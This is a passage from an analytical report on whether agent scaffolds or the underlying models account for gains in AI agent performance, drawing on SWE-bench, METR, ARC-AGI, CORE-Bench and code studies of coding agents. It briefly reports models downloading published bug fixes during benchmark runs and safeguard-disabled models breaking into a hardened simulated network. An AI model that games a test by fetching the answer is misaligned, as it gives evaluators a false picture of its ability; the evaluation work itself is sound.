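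On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked version of SWE-bench, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of tasks. Swapping the scaffold also changed 13%, while swapping the model changed 26%. On 445 easier tasks, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by only 0.2 points on average, even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request and mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

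Liu and Han did find real effects for particular pairs of model and scaffold. Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger set. The likely cause is that Claude Code prompts the model to continue when a response reaches its maximum length, and OpenCode does not. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Raising the limit and rerunning the affected tasks increased the successes from 86 to 99 out of 146, which fits this explanation but could still be luck. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the order reversed on the hard tasks, where OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points, but the gap on the larger set was under 2 points.

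Cost also depended on which model was paired with which scaffold. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost only 8% more per attempt than the cheapest. GLM-5.3-Flash cost 4.28 yuan per solved task in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in how many tasks it solved. A scaffold with a short prompt can still be expensive if it takes more steps, because each step resends the history. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold, took 141 steps on a typical task, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens.

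*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern on 642 coding tasks that are harder to game. It tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Pi. The gap between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The first two models solved at least 95% of the tasks in every scaffold, so a better scaffold could raise their scores only slightly. Inkling, the weakest model, had more room to improve, and on the 51 hardest tasks it solved 32 in OpenCode and 21 in Pi. Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent as in Pi.

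The 40-fold difference that Vats and Golev reported looks too large next to these results. Their figures for Goose with Qwen work out to roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is shorter than even mini-SWE-agent's fixed opening text. An average turn should be much larger, because it normally includes the whole conversation so far. Vats and Golev relied on each scaffold's own token count and list differences in counting among the probable causes, so Goose may have counted fewer of the tokens it sent. A difference of two to four times is better supported.

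### Labs' own scaffolds on their own models

If co-training protects the labs, their models should do clearly better in their own scaffolds.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is roughly how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. Critics doubted its results because it used its own general scaffolds, even though the labs had put so much work into theirs. In response, METR compared the two kinds of scaffold in a note of February 2026. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in its own version of ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, its more elaborate scaffold. Triframe has copies of the model propose several actions before each step and other copies rate them.

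To judge whether a difference was real, the researcher resampled the results at random many times and recalculated both time horizons. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the resamples, about what chance would produce. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which leans towards Triframe but is not statistically significant.

The comparison slightly favored METR's scaffolds. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each lab's scaffold was compared with whichever of METR's two seemed to suit the model better. The researcher also used ordinary GPT-5, although OpenAI had a version tuned for Codex, and described the software connecting the labs' scaffolds to the test as rough. A shortage of tokens was also a concern, but raising Claude Code's budget from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

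More important, people use Claude Code and Codex interactively, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes finished by offering further help, even though no user was present. A scaffold tuned for conversation could therefore be much more useful to customers without scoring higher on this test.

Liu and Han's results for Claude Opus 5.5 support the same conclusion. Of the 45 hard tasks, the model solved 36, 37 and 36 in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On the larger set, Claude Code led by about 2 points, which may be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 hard tasks with DeepSeek's own scaffold, in the middle of its range with the other three scaffolds.

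Co-training can, however, tie a model to a scaffold. Liu and Han cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, who found that models fine-tuned on records of one scaffold's runs lost as much as 29 points when moved to another scaffold. Either the labs train their main models in enough different settings to avoid this, or the tasks above are too easy or too unlike real use to reveal it. On present evidence, a lab's scaffold gives its own model an advantage of a few points at most in autonomous coding.

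That is good news for outsiders, though in these tests they only draw level with the labs.

### Whether scaffolds explain more than models

*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for scaffolds. It relies entirely on existing results from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public collection that records the accuracy and cost of agents in fields such as coding, web browsing and science. Most of the leaderboard's tests run both a general-purpose scaffold and one built for that test.

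Gundlach and colleagues found that switching from the general scaffold to a specialist one could achieve the same accuracy about 100 times more cheaply in the strongest cases. Since the price of a fixed level of performance falls about tenfold a year, they equate that with two years of progress in models. The comparison relies on curves that join each scaffold's best combinations of price and accuracy, so the two points compared may belong to different models. It also uses only one general scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and a better general scaffold would have shrunk the advantage. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this last limit and add that the specialist scaffolds may fit their own tests too closely to be much use elsewhere.

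They also compared how much of the variation in accuracy scaffolds and models each explain. A baseline that predicted accuracy from the cost of a run and the test it belonged to explained about 52% of the variation, adjusted for the number of variables. Adding the identity of the scaffold to this baseline improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model.

This result is weaker than it sounds because the method favours scaffolds in two ways. Better models often cost more to run, so accounting for cost first attributes part of the models' contribution to cost. The method also estimates a single effect for each model across all the tests, while most scaffolds appear on only one test and get an effect fitted to it. The calculation supports the narrower claim that, among runs of equal cost on this leaderboard, the scaffold was a better guide to accuracy than the model. Claude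 did the analysis under the researchers' direction, and they call it a first pass.

Dan and colleagues reached nearly the opposite result in a balanced experiment that ran every model in every scaffold on every task. The task accounted for 32% of the variation in success, the model for 2.7% and the scaffold for 0.3%. Nearly all the rest was run-to-run variation. Both the model and scaffold shares are small because most combinations solved nearly every task, but the model's share is nine times the scaffold's. Liu and Han quote a similar contrast from *Agents' Last Exam*, where scores varied by 4.9 points across five scaffolds with the model fixed, and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the scaffold fixed.

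Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used the same leaderboard as Gundlach and colleagues to test whether two scaffolds would rank the same models in the same order. Agreement ranged from 0.151 to 0.852 across nine tests, where 1 means perfect agreement. On some tests, then, the choice of scaffold largely decides which model looks best. The estimates are rough because six of the nine tests had only two scaffolds, and on one of those six, a programming contest, only one model had run in both.

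A scaffold can also change which tasks a model solves without raising its total. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in each of two scaffolds, but the results differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. If each scaffold had its own strengths, an agent that chose between them could outscore both. Liu and Han looked for such strengths by checking whether tasks that only one scaffold solved in a first run were again solved only by that scaffold in a second. For two Qwen models on the hard coding tasks, 5 tasks stayed with the same scaffold and 7 switched, which is about what chance would produce.

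### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement is due to chance. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test of three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. The gap between a model's best and worst scaffold reached 26.7 points, about as large as Starace's, but that is a difference of only four tasks, and none of the gaps was statistically significant. Picking the best and worst of several scaffolds also exaggerates the difference, because the best was probably lucky and the worst unlucky. According to Liu and Han, a test with 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, and detecting a 5-point difference reliably takes about 445 tasks.

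The measured benefit of a scaffold depends on the baseline. Almost any scaffold looks impressive next to a plain prompt, as many did in 2023, or next to a badly connected scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study by Zheng and colleagues in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% with a full one. The studies that found small gaps mostly compared finished products already in use. They measured the gain from switching products, which is much smaller than the gain from having a working scaffold at all.

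Tools can produce large gaps between scaffolds when one has a tool that the others can't replace. A question about an obscure web page is very hard without a good way to search. In coding, a command line can stand in for most other tools. Liu and Han removed Claude Code's file-editing tools in one test and its command line in another, and both times Claude Opus 5 finished within one task of its normal score on the hard set. Internet access can also corrupt a coding comparison, because a scaffold with a better web tool might score higher by making it easier to find a published fix. In Liu and Han's early runs, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts, so Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut the connection.

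Limits on time and tokens favour some designs over others. Vats and Golev stopped every attempt after 15 minutes, so a slow scaffold could fail a task it would have solved with more time. A design like LATS, which uses 80 times the computation to improve accuracy, would do much better with no limit than with a tight one. Each result therefore applies to a scaffold at a given budget, and few of the studies tried more than one budget.

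The effect of the scaffold probably also depends on the type of task, though the evidence is thin. Liu and Han also tested spreadsheet editing with one model and could rule out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. Differences in tools may explain Starace's larger gaps just as well as the subject of the questions does, so these results don't establish that scaffolds matter for research questions and not for coding.

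Gundlach and colleagues combine accuracy and cost, which is reasonable for a buyer. But a scaffold that gets the same score for a third of the price doesn't directly enable an agent to do harder tasks. It may still matter indirectly, because cheaper runs allow more attempts and let more people afford to use agents.

### What swapping scaffolds cannot show

These experiments measure how much the choice of scaffold matters at one moment, but they can't show who made scaffolds better. When good ideas spread quickly, we would expect small gaps between scaffolds regardless of who had the ideas first. For example, if a volunteer had invented every important part of a modern scaffold and every company had copied those parts within a year, researchers who then swapped the volunteer's scaffold for a company's would find almost no difference. They would find the same if a lab had invented the parts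 and volunteers had copied them.

Holding the model fixed also hides part of what scaffolds have contributed. A lab that has watched people use agent loops can train its next model to work well in them. The new model will then do well even in a 100-line scaffold, and the gain will look like the model's contribution. The good results of mini-SWE-agent therefore fit Habryka's prediction about thin scaffolds and a history in which outsiders worked out what labs should train for equally well.

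The experiments also don't compare hobbyists with labs. Academics wrote mini-SWE-agent, the payments company Block started Goose, and an evaluation organisation built Triframe. When one of these matches Claude Code or Codex, it shows that frontier labs aren't alone in building good scaffolds, but it is weak evidence about people who build agents in their spare time.

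## Whether scaffold gains last when the next model arrives

A scaffold that adds ten points to one model's score may add nothing to the next model's, because the newer model may do unprompted what the older one did only with the scaffold. If that usually happens, people who improve scaffolds bring capabilities forward by a few months, and the labs determine how far agents eventually get. If the gains carry over and grow with each new model, better scaffolds account for more of the long-run progress, whoever builds them. Testing several scaffolds at a single date isn't enough to distinguish these cases, so the useful evidence comes from tracking scaffolds or models over time.

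### One model in 35 releases

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, used one fixed model to test 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding scaffold that Alibaba adapted from Google's Gemini CLI. The code is open, but Alibaba also trains the Qwen models, so this is a model developer's scaffold, not a hobbyist's. Each release attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice, for 3,500 runs in all. The researchers ran the model, Qwen3-Next-80B, on their own server so that nobody could update it partway through.

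The releases solved between 23% and 39% of the tasks, averaging 30.5%. The rank correlation between release order and score was 0.208, too weak to distinguish from chance (*p* = 0.231). But token use clearly rose, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, partly because newer versions took 18% more turns and opened with longer instructions.

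For example, version 0.1.5 came out a day after 0.1.4, with rewritten search tools and a new way of presenting tool results to the model. Both versions solved 26% of the tasks, but the newer one used 52% more tokens. It had passed all of Alibaba's automated checks, which tested whether the software ran correctly, not how well the agent worked.

Much of the variation in scores is probably noise. The two attempts at a task had different outcomes 12.3% of the time, and at that rate the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points. The observed scores spanned 16. That noise could have hidden a steady improvement of a few points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues stress that the score peaked early and never recovered, but elsewhere they give 39.4% for version 0.4.1, which would match the early peak. They stopped every attempt after ten minutes, which may have hurt the newer versions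 because they took more turns.

Some of the work was not meant to help the scaffold fix more bugs. The largest change added a format for streaming input and output, and another prepared the interface for translation. Von Hippel found that manufacturers of scientific instruments also concentrated on convenience, which a bug-fixing test does not measure. Still, several months of intense development on a working scaffold produced nothing like the gains that a new model often brings, at least with this one fairly small model.

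### A hundred lines and newer models

The history of mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line academic agent, offers the opposite comparison, in which the scaffold stays simple while the models change. Its builders released a much larger scaffold, SWE-agent, in 2024, then asked whether an agent a hundred times simpler would work nearly as well. According to *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, the project's own description, mini-SWE-agent scores over 74% on SWE-bench Verified. The best model of 2023 scored about 2% on the original SWE-bench, which included some faulty tasks.

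SWE-bench now uses mini-SWE-agent by default to compare models, so that differences in score come from the models. Mini-SWE-agent is a loop with one tool, and contains very little that could make an agent better at programming. Most of the progress since 2023 on this kind of task must therefore have come from the models, including any training the labs gave them for working in loops.

It is less clear that newer models have made the extra features of SWE-agent, the larger scaffold, unnecessary. Testing this would require running an old model in both SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent. If the old model did much better in SWE-agent, the extra features once helped and newer models no longer need them. Equal performance in both would mean the features never helped much.

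Fixing a bug is also a short, self-contained job. A program that only passes commands back and forth has no memory of last week's work and no way to ask for approval before deleting something, but SWE-bench doesn't test either feature.

### Three rounds of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests provide a better record of outsiders' scaffolds competing with new models. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, keeps some puzzles unpublished and uses them to check outsiders' results.

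Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call the outsiders' main method the refinement loop. It typically works like this:

1. The model proposes many candidate rules, either as short programs or as written instructions.
2. The scaffold tries each candidate on the example pairs, for which it has the right answers.
3. The model sees where the best candidates went wrong and revises them.
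4. The loop repeats until a candidate gets every example right, and the scaffold applies that candidate to the new grid.

On the first version of the test, individuals led for much of 2024. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Ryan Greenblatt at 43.0% in June, at a cost of $40,000, and Jeremy Berman at 53.6% in December, for $2,900. The test had 100 puzzles, according to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), so Berman paid about $29 for each. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 model was much more accurate than Berman's entry but also much more expensive, scoring 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025).

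The second version was harder, and the lead changed several times in four months. The scores below come from ARC Prize, ARC Prize (2025), TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) and IntuitionLabs. For Pang and Berman, the cost per puzzle is the leaderboard's total cost divided by 120.

| Date | System | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | Eric Pang's scaffold | 26.0% | about $4 |
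| 16 September 2025 | Jeremy Berman's scaffold | 29.4% | about $30 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro alone | 31% | $0.81 |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 alone | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45% | $77.16 |
| 5 December 2025 | Poetiq's scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | $30.57 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro alone | 54.2% | – |

Within a few months, Gemini 3 Pro alone did slightly better than Berman's scaffold had with an earlier model, for less than a thirtieth of the price. Poetiq, a start-up, then put Gemini 3 Pro in a refinement loop and gained 23 points, at 38 times the cost of running the model alone. Poetiq's system also beat Deep Think, Google's own method of spending more computation on a question, at less than half the cost. Poetiq announced its result on 20 November, and ARC Prize verified it on 5 December. Before the end of December, GPT-5.2 Pro had matched that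 result without an outside scaffold.

Poetiq moved its loop to GPT-5.2 without training or specially adjusting the model, and reported 75%, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. That score is for the published puzzles, so it isn't directly comparable with the 54%, but it suggests that the same scaffold still helped a newer model. Poetiq also reported a similar gain with Claude Opus 4.5, at about $60 per puzzle.

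Some of the progress labs have made in catching up with scaffolds may be specific to these puzzles. The model receives the grids as numbers, and ARC Prize noticed Gemini 3 Deep Think translating them into the correct ARC colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Its training data therefore probably included many ARC puzzles. A model trained on a type of puzzle can overtake a scaffold on it without learning a more general version of what the scaffold does.

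Outsiders also kept improving without any frontier model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the top score on unpublished ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in ARC Prize's yearly contest rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. All the winning solutions are open source and run offline. This is impressive evidence of what outsiders can do, but it is only partly evidence about scaffolds, because some contestants adapt the model itself while it works on a puzzle.

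ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that have no stated rules or goals. An agent scores well by finishing them in about as few moves as a person needs. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best verified score for a model rose from 0.51% at launch to 7.78% in July, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

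That same month, several outside teams reported scores near 100% on the published games. Zeng and colleagues built a scaffold in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan moves. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the published games in the official test and 95.35% with this scaffold.

The gap is so large that the scaffold must have helped a great deal, but the scores are inflated. Zeng and colleagues reran any game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Anyone can also study the published games before designing a scaffold for them, which can raise scores further. ARC Prize demonstrated this in April by building as much human intelligence as it could into a scaffold, which scored 95.3%.

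In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reported a simpler reason for its model's poor results. Two settings had been off, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and another that compressed long histories. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

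OpenAI's next model scored higher with both kinds of scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September, reports a score of 62.7% on unpublished games with the standard scaffold, in which the model carries forward only the notes it selects. With a scaffold that preserved its reasoning and compressed long histories, GPT-6 Astra scored 98.6% at the same reasoning effort and 99.9% at a slightly lower one. This scaffold also cost less to run, because the model could reuse earlier work.

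A new model raised the best verified score from 7.78% to 62.7% in about two months, and a change of scaffold then added another 36 points. The scaffold was simple and mainly preserved reasoning from the model that had previously been discarded. It also depended on OpenAI, because outsiders can't read the preserved reasoning and only OpenAI's service can supply it.

### New models on a simulated company network

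A test of hacking ability shows an even sharper change between models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its hardest, Zero Energy, has strong defences and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their cyber safeguards turned off, broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, because an unrelated infrastructure fault ended its twelfth run.

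This looks like strong evidence that models drive progress, but the comparison is clean only if all three models ran in the same scaffold. The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network and the disabled safeguards but not the scaffold. Even an identical scaffold might have suited the newer models better. GPT-5.6 Sol looked hopeless at ARC-AGI-3 until OpenAI changed two settings, so a score of zero in one scaffold is weak evidence of what that model could do in a good one.

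Still, most of the difference seems likely to have come from the models. GPT-6 Astra also improved greatly on GPT-5.6 Sol in ARC Prize's tests, and AISI found a smaller improvement between models on an earlier range, a 32-step attack called The Last Ones. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, while Claude Mythos Preview completed 22 and finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No comparable record exists of an outside scaffold taking an older model from complete failure to complete success on a hard cyber range.

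### Training a model inside its scaffold

Co-training could make scaffold gains last for the labs but not for anyone else. A model rewarded for completing thousands of tasks in the lab's scaffold also learns its details, such as the exact form in which its editing tool expects a change. The lab can also adjust the scaffold to suit how the new model behaves. Gundlach and colleagues point out that this would be very hard for outsiders to copy, because training a frontier model around their own scaffold would cost too much. They add that their data can't show whether Anthropic already benefits from co-training.

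Suggestive evidence comes from CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the findings of a published scientific paper from its code and data. The team behind the test had written a scaffold, CORE-Agent, to compare models on equal terms, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 42% in it. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told them that the model did far better in Claude Code. They checked and got 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*. Correcting grading errors later raised this to 95%, but the 42% comes from the original grading, so 78% is the fair comparison.

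Among other Claude models, Sonnet 4.5 rose from 44% in CORE-Agent to 62% in Claude Code, and the older Sonnet 4 rose from 33% to 47%. Opus 4.1, however, scored 51% in CORE-Agent and almost 10 points less in Claude Code. The test has only about 40 tasks, so Opus 4.1's drop is about four tasks and could be luck. The gap for Opus 4.5 is about 15 tasks, which is much harder to attribute to luck.

The team offers two possible explanations. Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in CORE-Agent may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The second explanation fits METR's results better, since Opus 4.5 did about as well there in a plain loop as in Claude Code. But METR used different tasks, and reproducing a paper may require abilities that METR's tasks did not.

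Running Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench in mini-SWE-agent would help decide between the two explanations. A score near 78% would mean CORE-Agent had become a handicap, while a score near 42% would suggest co-training.

Under both explanations, people who maintain scaffolds outside the labs are at a disadvantage. Under the first, each new model fits the lab's scaffold better than theirs. Under the second, they have to keep deleting instructions that used to work, and they may not find out which ones until after a model's release, while a lab can test its scaffold on the new model months earlier.

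### Whether models absorb scaffolds

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, argued in a podcast interview that engineering around a model might gain 10–20%, which the next model then wipes out (summarised in Alastair, 2026, *Inside Claude Code With Its Creator Boris Cherny*). His team could often either build a feature or wait a couple of months for a model that didn't need it. By his account, no part of Claude Code had existed six months earlier.

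Cherny's example was plan mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before it changes any code. He said the feature only adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model not to code yet, and that people might stop needing it within a month. He also said he started about 80% of his own sessions in plan mode.

Cherny's view deserves weight because he sees new models before the public does, though he also works for a company whose main product is the model. But rewriting a scaffold every six months would make little sense if scaffolds didn't matter. His account fits the idea that each scaffold's advantage is temporary, but a new advantage is nearly always available.

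Suppose that models on their own score 40%, 50% and 60% at six-month intervals, and that a good new scaffold always adds 5 points. The best agents then score 45%, 55% and 65%. All the growth comes from the models, but the best agents are always three months ahead of the models alone. If a scaffold adds *s* points and models gain *g* points a month, the scaffold puts agents *s*/*g* months ahead. Faster progress in models shortens that lead, and scaffolds speed up long-run growth only if *s* keeps rising.

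Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to remain at least as important as they are now. They think developers will spend more computation on designing scaffolds, and that scaffolds will increasingly coordinate several models on long jobs. They present this as speculation, and their data cover too short a period to show whether scaffolds have been improving. Even if they are right, outsiders may not benefit. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scaffolds will concentrate the industry further, because the expensive models may gain the most from them and the labs can train models and scaffolds together.

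ARC Prize takes a position between these two. It expects labs to build general-purpose refinement loops into the services they sell, while the best results on particular tasks continue to depend on specialised knowledge and on ways of checking answers outside the model. The ARC-AGI and CORE-Bench results fit this fairly well, although there are few of them. Instructions on how to do a task seem to become outdated quickly, as CORE-Agent's may have. A loop that tests candidate answers probably still helped GPT-5.2, and preserved reasoning certainly helped GPT-6 Astra, because each gave the model information it would otherwise have lacked.

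If that distinction holds, the specialist knowledge that may help outsiders innovate first should also help their work last. For example, a hospital pharmacist might write a check that compares an agent's proposed doses with the hospital's own rules. A better model would make fewer mistakes for the check to catch, but someone at the hospital would still have to supply its rules.

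## Who builds scaffolds and who copies whom

SWE-bench's public rankings and the source code of eleven agents, most of them examined at two dates, help show who builds scaffolds and where their features come from. Few hobbyists entered scaffolds in the rankings, and small companies often led. In the source code, the clearest copying is from Anthropic's Claude Code, by both rival labs and open projects.

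### Who entered the SWE-bench rankings

SWE-bench's Lite ranking uses 300 of the original tasks, and its Verified ranking uses 500 that people have checked. Anyone can submit results without explaining how they got them. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards*, therefore searched papers, blog posts, code repositories and LinkedIn pages to find out who was behind each of the 178 entries up to 17 July 2025. Their *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) extends the count to 212 entries by 18 September.

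| Type of submitter | Submitters, July | Entries, July | Entries, September | Best Verified score, September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 41 | 97 | 106 | 76.8% |
| Academics | 8 | 45 | 67 | 67.6% |
| Academics with companies, and university spin-offs | 14 | 23 | 25 | 64.6% |
| Open-source communities | 3 | 8 | 8 | 70.8% |
| Single developers | 2 | 2 | 2 | – |
| Unknown | 3 | 3 | 4 | 74.6% |

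Of the 41 companies, 23 had fewer than 50 employees. Open-source communities and single developers together supplied 10 of the 178 entries in July and none of the 34 that followed. Academics supplied 22 of those 34, but many of the August entries were runs of mini-SWE-agent with different models rather than new scaffolds.

SWE-bench's academic creators made the first entries, which solved at most about 20% of the tasks. Others began submitting in May and June 2024, and small companies then set many of the records. On Lite, Isoform reached 55% in January 2025 and Refact.ai later reached 60%. A group of academics then beat Refact.ai by one task out of 300, with 60.33%. On Verified, Refact.ai took the lead in June 2025 with 74.4%. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, reached 75.2% that month, and EPAM, a publicly traded software-services company, reached 76.8% in August.

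All three of these Verified leaders ran their scaffolds mainly on Anthropic's models. EPAM used Claude 4 Sonnet alone, Refact.ai paired it with OpenAI's o4-mini, and ByteDance combined three Claude models with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These outsiders beat Anthropic's own entry, which scored 73.2% with Claude 4 Opus, by 1.2 to 3.6 points. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because the models differed and nobody held computation equal. In July, the best entry that used only open-weight models scored 58.8%, so outsiders still needed the labs' models to compete for the lead.

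Hobbyists may be slightly more common than the table suggests, because someone who founds a one-person company counts as a company, and a community can be hard to distinguish from a single developer. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026), an analysis of 13 open-source coding agents, credits two of the three communities, Moatless and Aider, to one person each.

Both solo developers built on Moatless, a framework that can explore several possible fixes as branches of a tree. One called the work a "side project". Free code evidently helped individuals take part, but the better of their two entries solved only 30.3% of Lite, compared with 39% for Moatless's own best.

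Published code isn't a reliable sign of community work either. The open entry that led Verified in July came from ByteDance. Slightly more than half of the Verified entries that month had open code, and open and closed entries alternated in first place during 2025.

Rankings also attract people who want publicity. A start-up can use a high score to find customers, but someone who built a scaffold for their own work has little reason to pay for a run on 500 bug reports. Private scaffolds never appear, and 27 of the 178 entries in July did not include enough information to identify the model. The census may therefore have missed scaffolds built by many hobbyists.

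A newer census would be harder to interpret. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had considered almost impossible, a sign that the model had seen test material during training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Reading the code of eleven agents

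Barbaste and colleagues examined the code of eleven agents, about four million lines, without running it. Four come from companies that train leading models: Claude Code, Codex, Google's Gemini CLI, and Vibe from the French company Mistral. The other seven are open projects, but the list of providers describes only two, Aider and OpenClaw, as community projects. For example, the AI company Nous Research makes Hermes, and another company, Anomaly, makes OpenCode.

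The researchers tied their observations to particular releases and compared features such as loops, tools, memory and permissions. They had kept copies of eight of the eleven from an April 2026 edition, so they could see what had changed by July. Codex grew from 621,000 lines of code to about 1.12 million in that time, while Aider, one of the earliest open coding agents, received only 18 sets of changes. Few volunteer projects could add as much code as Codex did in three months. But more code doesn't make an agent more capable, and much of Codex's growth went into features such as plugins and voice.

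Rombaut left out Claude Code because Anthropic doesn't publish its source code. Barbaste and colleagues used a copy that had circulated publicly since March 2026, and in July they had no newer version to compare it with. They could therefore see what other developers took from Claude Code during those ninety days, but not what Anthropic took from anyone else. As a result, Anthropic may look more like a source of ideas, and less like a borrower, than it really is.

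Features can also look newer than they are. The OpenClaw release that the researchers examined in April already had a plugin for recalling memories before each reply, but their first edition did not describe it. Nearly all of the eleven agents are coding tools, as are SWE-bench's entries, so neither record can be used to test the prediction that outsiders lead by more in fields such as accounting and pharmacy.

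### What other developers took from Claude Code

A hook is a point in an agent's work where the scaffold runs a program the user has chosen. A team might use one to check every command before it runs and block any that touches the customer database. Claude Code names these points, such as PreToolUse for the moment before a tool runs. Codex now has hooks with nine of the same names, too many to be a coincidence. It adds PostCompact, for the moment after the scaffold compresses the conversation.

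Build systems and web frameworks have used hooks for decades, so OpenAI didn't need to get the idea from Anthropic. It did copy Anthropic's vocabulary, probably for commercial reasons. Codex also accepts Claude Code's plugin format and can import a user's saved Claude Code sessions and settings, all of which makes it easier for Claude Code's users to switch. The copying is better evidence that Anthropic had customers OpenAI wanted than that it had the best ideas about agents.

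Open projects benefit from compatibility too. OpenHands reads plugins in Claude Code's format, and OpenCode searches the folder where Claude Code keeps its skills, so people who use both agents can share skills between them. After Claude Code's source code became public in March, volunteers rewrote its architecture in other programming languages. Their version, Claw Code, gained about 100,000 stars on GitHub within days, though stars are public bookmarks and measure interest better than use.

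Skills are another convention from Anthropic. Each is a folder containing instructions for a particular kind of work and any scripts they require. The agent normally sees only the skill's name and description, and opens the rest when a task requires it. Anthropic also introduced the Model Context Protocol, which connects models to outside services. Nine of the eleven agents support skills, and eight support the protocol.

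It is hard to tell from those totals when the two conventions spread. In April, six of the eight agents supported skills and six supported the protocol. Both counts were the same for those eight in July, so the whole increase comes from Hermes, Pi and OpenCode, which Barbaste and colleagues had not studied before. Each convention had evidently reached most of these products before the comparison began.

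Developers don't have to adopt a lab's conventions. Pi's developer supports skills but rejects the protocol, and Pi's documentation tells people to write ordinary command-line tools with instructions that the agent can read.

Anthropic may have designed the format for skills, but anyone can write a skill. Hermes comes with 72 and offers another 102 that users can install. This resembles the mix of work by producers and users that Baldwin and von Hippel expected. If agents become good at specialised jobs because thousands of people have written skills for them, Anthropic's format will be only part of the reason.

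Software now writes some skills. A background process in Hermes reviews finished jobs, then writes new skills and corrects old ones. Barbaste and colleagues describe an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which an automated process revised a whole scaffold, starting from one with only a command line. The revised scaffold scored 71.9% on SWE-bench Verified, and the improvements carried over to models from several families. Such automation would make scaffolds cheaper for hobbyists to build, but labs would benefit too, and they can afford many more attempts.

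### The frameworks that nobody imported

If the labs had built their products on the open community's agent software, some of it should appear in their code. LangChain, the toolkit that Christiano mentioned in 2023, is the obvious candidate. LangChain and rivals such as AutoGen and CrewAI are frameworks that provide ready-made parts for building agents, so programmers don't have to write a loop or a tool system from scratch.

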